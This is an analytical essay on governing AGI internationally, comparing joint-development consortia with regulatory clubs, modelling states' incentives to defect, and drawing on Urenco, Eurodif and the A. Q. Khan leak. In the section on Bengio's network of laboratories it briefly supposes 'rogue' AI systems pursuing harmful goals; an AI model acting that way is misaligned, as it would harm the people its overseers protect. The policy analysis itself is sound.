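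Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because a global one would require the United States to give up too much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that authoritarian governments tend to make unsafe decisions, because they care most about keeping power and nobody corrects their leaders' mistakes.

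Forethought also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from replacing one ruler with a coalition. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, whereas going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to include many moral views, but it doesn't satisfy someone who wants a vote, because a Canadian who shares an Indian's opinions doesn't represent that Indian.

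A consortium of democracies must also decide what to do if a member stops being democratic. Chatham House points out that CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Suspending an observer is easy, but eight allies could hardly suspend the United States from a project that has half its computers on American soil.

A US-China project would include the two countries that matter most in the AI race. Most others would probably follow, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted. Some might hold out, since France and China stayed out of the treaty until 1992 and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The drawback is that nobody could check the two governments if they agreed to keep everyone else weak.

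*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that countries in a body open to all help set the agenda, rules and standards, and argues that this should make the results fairer and more legitimate. It bases this approach on the UN climate convention, in which countries participate as equals but have different responsibilities. The convention was adopted in 1992 and the Paris Agreement followed only in 2015, so a similar process for AI would probably be too slow to govern the next few generations of models.

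Allocating votes would also be difficult. Forethought calculates that one vote per country would give each of about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens once AGI exists. Forethought therefore favors fixed, weighted votes, but acknowledges that the weights could become very unfair as populations change.

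*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI laboratories. If 1,000 members were drawn at random from the world's population, about 180 would be Indian and 40 American, whereas MacAskill's proposal would give the United States 52% of a consortium's equity. Governments might ignore an assembly that has no chips or armies. But a small consortium could promise not to take certain irreversible steps without the assembly's approval, so that it could be founded quickly and still have much wider consent.

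### What outsiders would get

Excluded countries are more likely to obey rules that benefit them. Bengio suggested to a US advisory committee that a share of AI's benefits could give countries in the Global South a reason to sign a treaty. Forethought argues that countries that fear domination may steal models, neglect safety or attack data centres, so they need benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

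MacAskill's 10% of the equity would give most people very little. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and every country outside the nine founders was in good standing. The 10% would come to $100 billion, or about $13 for each person in those countries. India would get about $10 billion, or $7 a person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get $270 million, or $27,000 a person, because half of the money goes to countries in equal shares. This would be a cheap way to win over many small governments, but it would do little for most of the world's poor.

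Under the draft, members would also promise outsiders a fair share of newly valuable resources and pledge not to use AI to violate outsiders' sovereignty or persecute people on their soil. The draft doesn't define "fair" or set a penalty for breaking the pledge. Members would vote on whether a country was in good standing, so the countries that owed the share would decide whether they had to provide it. Even signed promises of this kind can fail. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but in 2014 Russia seized Crimea. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that amount two years late.

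Benefits are more secure when the recipient holds them. A consortium can cut off remote access within minutes and stop cash payments within a year, but it can't easily take back chips and can never be sure of recovering model weights. Yet the consortium needs to be able to withdraw benefits from countries that break the rules, so it has a reason to offer the benefits that are easiest to cancel. A fair compromise might be to pay money in advance to an independent trustee, who could withhold it only after a ruling by judges from outside the consortium.

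Access alone may not help much either. Ho and colleagues warn that countries without good internet connections, computing power or trained people will struggle to use advanced AI. A clinic with unreliable electricity, for example, might benefit more from a generator than from free access to the best AI model.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies rather than a single centre. Governments would provide most of the funding but would not run the laboratories. The laboratories would develop defensive AI to protect people from "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. Their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. They would share progress with one another, keep dangerous methods secret, and pass safe discoveries, such as medical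 ones, to universities and companies.

A multilateral umbrella organisation would set safety standards and rules for all the laboratories and might pool their computing power and part of their funding. It would also work with a globally representative body that sets standards for every country, including non-democratic ones. Bengio wants a link to an institution such as the UN so that a few rich countries don't keep all the power.

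If one member stopped being a democracy, the others would still have AI of similar strength. Suppose each of five democracies has a 5% chance of becoming authoritarian in the next 20 years. If only one of them has an advanced laboratory, there is a 5% chance that a dictator gains control of it. If all five have equal laboratories, the chance that dictators control three or more is about 0.1%. The true figure would be higher because democracies often fail for shared reasons, but five equal laboratories would still be much safer than one in this respect.

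The network's safety against accidents is less clear, because each of the five laboratories could create a rogue AI. Bengio replies that a rogue AI would face several good AIs that are at least as capable. This argument holds only if defence is about as easy as attack, which may not be true of an engineered virus, for example. Laboratories that share their methods might also share the flaw that caused the accident, which would make the defending systems unreliable too.

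Separate laboratories also cost more. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, so five would cost $33 billion. Pooling compute would save money, but whoever controlled the shared machines could become the single centre that Bengio wants to avoid. The laboratories could instead own their machines, share only findings and safety rules, and train somewhat smaller models. That might be enough for defensive research, though Bengio wants defensive AI to be more capable than the rogue systems it has to stop.

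### The power of a regulatory club

A regulatory club can refuse a licence or a shipment of chips, but it has no AGI of its own. Someone who captured it could do a good deal of economic damage but couldn't use it to run an army. Yet its rules would also bind people who had no vote. If the members of O'Keefe's club stopped chip exports to Kenya, Kenyan companies would be harmed by a decision they had no part in.

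The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same problem despite its nearly universal membership. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of the agency's inspections as adequate, because states accept them by treaty in return for civilian nuclear technology. But the agency's board can refer violations to the Security Council, which the great powers dominate. States without nuclear weapons, and people who live near nuclear plants, have little power to contest what happens next.

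Controls built into chips would make this more serious, because a club could slow down or switch off machines that a country already owned. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such steps should require approval from several countries, and that chipmakers should use open standards so that no single company or government controls the mechanism. A club could also let an accused country appeal to a panel that included non-members.

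A club also leaves AGI in the hands of companies. Forethought warns that a company's AI would by default obey the company's chief executive or governing body, and that neither has experience of governing political power. Strict licensing could make this worse by leaving only a few firms able to work on the most powerful models, as Bengio cautioned in 2023. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he nevertheless called for licensing frontier AI as governments license medicines and aircraft, and named the concentration of power as one of three global threats. The two positions are compatible if the club checks whom each model obeys as well as whether it is safe, and licenses any developer that meets its safety standards.

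## Incentives to defect

Votes, licences and profit shares protect a member only while the others keep their promises. Any government may at some point see an advantage in breaking its own, and the incentives to do so in a joint-development consortium differ from those in a regulatory club.

### Five ways to defect

| Way to defect | Threat to a consortium | Threat to a regulatory club |
|---|---|---|
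| Paying too little | High, because training is expensive | Low, because inspectors are cheap |
| Leaving with know-how | High, because staff learn how to train models | Low, because inspectors mainly learn how to test them |
| Running a secret programme | High if members have promised to stop their own training | High if the club limits training |
| Seizing the facilities | High, from the host state | None, unless the club keeps chips at shared sites |
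| Going easy on national companies | High for a training monopoly, low for others | High |

Members are tempted to underpay even when the project is worth the money. Suppose seven countries share a laboratory's results equally, and every euro spent produces two euros of benefit. A country that contributes €70 million creates €140 million of benefit but receives only €20 million of it, so it would prefer that the other six pay. If the laboratory publishes everything, the country gets the results even if it pays nothing. EFAI has this problem because it is committed to open science. Its members have also promised computing time, which is easier to skimp on than cash because a computing centre can offer hours on its oldest chips.

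Members can also fall behind on their commitments without meaning to cheat. Eurodif, a consortium that enriched uranium for reactors at a plant in France, sold each member a fixed share of its output. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an independent expert group, Italy took 23%, but when its nuclear programme slowed, it tried to change terms that made it pay for fuel it couldn't use. A government whose ministries come to prefer a cheaper American model may likewise want to change the terms of its contributions to an AI consortium.

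A government that favours its national champion through lax enforcement gets the jobs and tax revenue, while most of the added danger falls on other countries. It can do this without openly breaking any rule, by hiring too few inspectors or accepting the company's own account of a test, which makes lax enforcement harder to prove than a missed payment.

### When a member stays

A simple model shows what these temptations depend on. A member stays if

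S > G − p × F

where S is its share of the joint benefit, G is what it expects to gain by going alone, p is the chance that the others detect this, and F is the penalty if they do. All the numbers below are invented, in billions of euros.

Suppose a country has a 15% share of a consortium whose work is worth 400, so its share, S, is worth 60. It considers leaving and secretly using the consortium's methods to train its own model, although it has promised to keep those methods confidential. It would spend 30 for a 20% chance of winning a prize of 500, so its expected gain before any penalty, G, is 70. The project would take 24 months, and its former partners would have a 3% chance of discovering it each month, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. If detected, the country would lose chips and trade worth 40. Leaving is therefore worth 70 − 0.52 × 40, or about 49. This is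 less than 60, so the country stays.

A member of a regulatory club might value the club at 20, mostly because the rules restrain careless developers elsewhere. Letting its national company ignore the rules would give the company an extra 10% chance of the same prize, so G is 50. The company would need 18 months, and inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing each month, or 60% over the whole period. The penalty, exclusion from members' markets and chip exports, is 60. Cheating is therefore worth 50 − 0.60 × 60, or about 14, which is less than the 20 the club is worth, so the country complies.

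| | Consortium: staying / leaving | Club: complying / cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60 / 49: stays | 20 / 14: complies |
| Prize and joint benefit both double | 120 / 149: leaves | 40 / 64: cheats |
| Building takes only six months | 60 / 63: leaves | 20 / 34: cheats |

Doubling the prize makes both countries defect because the penalty doesn't grow with it. An increase of 27% would be enough in the consortium and 21% in the club. A shorter building time has the same effect because inspectors get fewer chances to discover the project. Both changes are likely as AI improves, so an agreement that holds today could fail when it matters most.

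A larger prize tempts only strong members to leave, and it gives weak ones more reason to stay. If the country's chance of success alone were 10% instead of 20%, doubling the prize would raise the value of staying to 120 and the value of leaving only to 49. For an AI consortium, this means that the United States is a riskier partner than Luxembourg.

Another assumption of the model is that a defector gives up its share. But a country that stays in the consortium and runs a secret programme keeps its share until the others catch it. It gains 70 and has a 52% chance of losing 100 (the penalty plus its share), so on average it comes out ahead. Only a chance of detection above 70% would deter it. The club member would also come out slightly ahead by cheating. Secret cheating is therefore a greater danger than open departure, and partners shouldn't be much reassured that nobody has left.

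*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that each decide whether to pause or advance until the next review. Each prefers a joint pause to a race, but most prefers to advance while the other pauses. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance. Monitoring helps only if someone discovers the breach and responds in time, because a late breakout is irreversible in the model.

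*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the first state to break an agreement that relies on verification may gain less by doing so, although such an agreement may look less stable because states could break it suddenly. That makes sense if the other side has kept its chips and staff and can restart just as quickly, as members of a regulatory club could. Members of a consortium who had closed their own laboratories would take much longer to respond, so the first to leave would have a bigger head start.

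### A stake in the project and the ability to leave it

Joint work changes every term in the model except the penalty. Members have a larger stake than they would in a club. They can also watch one another, since a French engineer will probably notice if half the German team disappears or a block of chips stops reporting its work. But the German team also learns how to train a frontier model. Suppose five years in the consortium raise the first country's chance of succeeding alone from 20% to 30%. Leaving is then worth 99, and to keep the country, the consortium would have to increase its share from 15% to 25%, which it couldn't do for ten members at once.

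The IAEA group found the same conflict in uranium enrichment, which increases the proportion of uranium atoms that sustain a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Staff from several countries watch one another, but the partners may learn things they can misuse at home.

Europe's two uranium enrichment consortia took opposite approaches to sharing sensitive technology. In Eurodif, only France held it, while Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested money and were entitled to fuel. Urenco's three members, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, shared theirs. The expert group thinks Urenco's approach suits partners that already have their own know-how, and Eurodif's suits those that don't. But because Eurodif's other partners lacked the know-how, they had to rely on France's confidential assessment of what should replace the plant's technology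 when it became outdated.

An AI consortium modeled on Eurodif would guarantee members use of a model but not give them its weights or training methods. Withholding these would remove most of the risk that members leave and build alone, but it would also leave them almost as dependent on the host as they are now on American companies.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

The three governments signed Urenco's founding treaty in Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), covers most kinds of defection. A Joint Committee of the three governments decides unanimously on security, exports and the location of plants. Members may not use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A member that wants to start new commercial research must first offer the work to the joint companies, and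 can go ahead alone only if they haven't accepted within four months. No member can give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years. After that it must give a year's notice, and it must still protect secrets after it leaves.

These rules didn't stop Urenco's members from keeping their own capabilities. Each had invested heavily in its own centrifuge and wouldn't give it up, so in 1974 they agreed to continue with separate designs. Until 1993 Urenco was in practice three national companies, each able to design, build and run centrifuges without the others.

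None of Urenco's three member countries has left, but being able to leave has given members leverage. In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians hesitated to expand the Almelo plant to supply Brazil, a military dictatorship that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Dirk Bannink's critical history of Urenco in the newsletter *Nuclear Monitor*, Britain and West Germany threatened not to renew the Urenco treaty in 1981, and West Germany also threatened to build a plant at home. The Dutch approved the expansion. A member that can build alone may therefore get its way by threatening to leave.

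The worst loss of know-how came from outside the membership. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with FDO, a Dutch subcontractor. According to *Part 1* (2021), a blog post summarising a British government file on the affair, he worked on secret documents because of a misunderstanding about his clearance. He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge, and colleagues saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He took documents home, where his wife helped to translate them, and he asked staff to photograph drawings. The file contains no sign that he had planned a theft when he arrived, and India's 1974 nuclear test may have prompted it.

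The Dutch removed Khan from centrifuge work in 1975, and at the end of that year he stayed in Pakistan after a holiday. Under Urenco's rules, the Joint Committee had to approve access for anyone from a fourth country. A British minister told Parliament that the Dutch had not asked for approval, had not told the committee that Khan had left, and did not report the apparent breach until long afterwards (Hansard, 1979). According to Bannink, the official notice came on 16 June 1979, after the press had reported the story. An earlier warning might have stopped a British company from selling Pakistan about 20 inverters, devices that control the speed of centrifuges, which it shipped in August 1978.

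The Dutch may have had reasons besides embarrassment to stay silent. Dawn reported that Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister in 1975, later said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court acquitted him because it was unclear whether he had received the summons. In 2004 he admitted selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

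The Netherlands gained nothing from the leak at Urenco, the uranium enrichment consortium, so its offence was to enforce security laxly and then conceal the breach. Its partners took about four years to find out, and the only penalty was a diplomatic protest. A government that discovered one of its citizens had copied an AI consortium's weights would have the same reasons to keep quiet. Shared staff wouldn't necessarily bring the breach to light, since Urenco's partners had a committee that met about four times a year and still heard nothing.

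At first the partners changed little. The Joint Committee decided that the rules were adequate in principle but poorly applied, so the three countries' security authorities would now report regularly on compliance. Britain had put inverters under export control in November 1978, and in early 1979 it added inverter components and equipment for making centrifuge parts. The Dutch prepared a new export list that would also cover technical documents, according to Hansard. But between 1985 and 1990, former employees of MAN, a German company with a large stake in Urenco's German partner, copied the blueprints of the latest centrifuge and sold them to Iraq.

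When Urenco reorganised in 1993, it concentrated plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany, so a member that left would now find it difficult to make new centrifuges. In the 2000s Urenco moved its designs into a separate technology company, which it later co-owned with the French firm Areva. The plants are now "black boxes" whose operators can't see the technology inside. In *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) thought these protections relatively robust, although a few regulators and builders still see some of the secrets.

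Pollack (2011), in *Rethinking Multinational Consortia*, asks whether there has ever been a bigger disaster for non-proliferation than Urenco. The results were terrible, but a purely Dutch project could also have hired A. Q. Khan. The consortium brought in the German centrifuge design, which a Dutch mistake then exposed. An AI consortium would carry the same risk if it gave every member's staff access to the other members' best methods.

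Pollack also describes Eurochemic, a European consortium in Belgium for extracting plutonium from used fuel. By 1970 it had begun publishing schematic blueprints and operating results. North Korea used its technology without having to steal it. EFAI's commitment to open science would also make spying on most of its work unnecessary.

### Copying weights and copying centrifuges

Stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen centrifuge designs. After Khan returned, Pakistan still needed foreign parts, including 6,200 steel tubes, and years of engineering. A thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model the same day. A large model's weights also fit on a USB stick, which Bannink notes can now hold a cubic metre of documents.

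Model weights can be harder to steal than the designs Khan copied. He could learn from a drawing by looking at it and record what he saw in a notepad. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers or write them down at home, so a laboratory that keeps the weights on a few machines and limits outgoing data has a chance of stopping the theft. Khan's methods would work much better on the consortium's training techniques. A researcher can remember why one mixture of data worked and another failed, and can legally take that knowledge to a new job.

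Stolen weights also lose value faster than stolen centrifuge designs. The centrifuges that inspectors found in Iran in 2003 were recognisably of Dutch origin, almost 30 years after Khan left the Netherlands. An AI model can fall well behind the frontier in a year, and its weights don't contain the methods for building the next one. A member that wants to leave and compete needs people and methods more than a copy of the current model, though a copy might be enough for a terrorist group.

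### Seizure by the host state

The IAEA's experts used the term "breakout" for a host country expelling the foreign staff from a shared nuclear plant, withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and running the plant for itself. They hoped other countries would respond during the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. Partners in a shared data centre would not have that time, because the chips, power supply and model would already be working when the host seized it. The host could immediately use the model to help build a better one. It could also shut its partners out by law, as the US Congress shut Britain out of nuclear work in 1946.

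The best time to seize a consortium's facilities is just after it succeeds, when the partners have paid the costs and the technology is available to take. Forethought cites the risk that the United States would do this after AGI arrives as the reason for several safeguards in MacAskill's plan. If the host were a small country, officials hostile to its partners would be less tempted to seize the facilities, and the country would be more exposed to retaliation. Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest as a host for MAGIC, could hardly keep a frontier laboratory running if the other members cut off its chip supply. The United States could, and it is also the country most likely to insist on being the host.

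A proposal to turn Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz into a multinational one raised similar fears that the host would take it over. Sir John Thomson, a former British diplomat who promoted the idea, replied that international staff and black-box technology would make this harder. The staff would at least notice a takeover, but their departure might not stop it. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, most of the foreign pilots walked out, but Egyptian and newly hired pilots kept the ships moving.

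Thomson and Geoffrey Forden also wanted centrifuges that could destroy themselves. Arms Control Wonk's *Forden and Thomson in JIR* (2006) describes one possible mechanism, in which stopping the rotor would ruin a bearing that is very difficult to make. An AI consortium could apply the same principle by using chips that stop unless they receive a new permission code every week, signed by most of the members. This would be more reliable than a kill switch, because the host controls the building and could block the shutdown signal by cutting a cable. To keep the chips running without permission, the host would have to forge the code or rebuild them. However, a failure in the permission system could cut off the model for every hospital that used it.

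### Remedies

| Remedy | Main purpose | Use in a regulatory club |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Limiting what a host can seize | Little, because companies own the sites |
| Jointly held keys | Making a seized site useless | Possible, through permission codes in exported chips |
| Staged access | Limiting what a leaver can take | Yes, for chip deliveries and benefits |
| Loss of chip supply | Punishing any serious breach | Yes; it is the club's main penalty |
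| Compensation for companies | Discouraging training outside the agreement | Only if the club stops companies from training |

Spreading data centres across members ensures that no host can seize all the chips. If the United States seized its half under MacAskill's plan, the allies would still have the other half and could continue without it. But if the American half held the model weights, the United States would also keep a complete model, so it could still gain a great deal by defecting.

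Jointly held keys complement dispersal, since a host that seized a site would find only encrypted files unless the model was running at the time. Protected chips could close this gap once they can hold a full-sized model. They would work like Urenco's black boxes, which let a host country run centrifuges without access to the technology inside. A club could also build joint permission codes into the chips it exports, though importers would probably demand a vote on the codes before buying any.

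Under staged access, a new member first gets the finished model, then joins some research programmes, and sees the most valuable methods only after several years of good conduct. This reduces what an early leaver can take, but it also gives new members less reason to stay, because their share of the benefits is smallest at the start. Urenco's ten-year minimum membership is a useful addition, although a government willing to break the treaty could ignore it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-compete clauses that would bar MAGIC's scientists from similar AI projects after they leave. Training methods go out of date quickly, so a two-year ban might be enough. But California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce ordinary non-compete clauses, and no clause can be enforced against a scientist who goes home to a government that wants the knowledge.

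A club can also deliver its benefits in stages. If it supplies chips every year instead of selling a country five years' supply at once, the country always has something to lose. Cutting off that supply is then a better penalty than a fine, because chips become more valuable as the prize grows. In the consortium example, a penalty that doubled along with the prize would reduce the value of leaving from 149 to 128. Leaving would still be worth more than staying, but by a much smaller margin.

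The penalty takes effect slowly, however. A country that replaces a quarter of its chips each year loses only a quarter of its computing power in the first year of an embargo. That would hurt a project lasting several years but would come too late to stop one that took six months. In a consortium, as in O'Keefe's club, an embargo would also do little harm to the United States.

A club can also punish lax governments through their companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal for an international organisation that would certify whether each state enforces common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so if a government protected a careless company, all its other AI companies would lose their foreign customers. There is a working precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed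 since 1992 how well other governments supervise their airlines. Airlines from a country that fails can't add routes to the United States. Mexico failed in 2021 and took more than two years to regain its rating. The method depends on having a market that others need, and the largest such market for AI is also the United States.

Some rules against secret AI programmes are easy to adopt if states agree on them before anyone has a reason to object. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests banning data centres in bunkers and on submarines, and tracking chips early, because either step would make a secret programme less likely. A consortium with a training monopoly needs such rules as much as a club does.

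Compensation addresses the companies' own reasons to resist. Urenco's members were unwilling to abandon centrifuges they had already paid for, and AI companies have invested far more. A company with a 10% chance of winning a €500 billion prize would want about €50 billion to stop training, but if the prize doubled a year later, its owners would regret the deal and press their government to cancel it. Shares in the consortium avoid this problem because their value rises with the prize. MacAskill's plan offers companies both shares and training contracts, which also give their engineers work. Companies that didn't win a contract would still need a reason to accept, and Urenco's rule on new research could help. A company would first offer the consortium any idea it wanted to pursue, and could go ahead alone, below the limit on training, if the consortium rejected the idea or didn't answer within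 four months.
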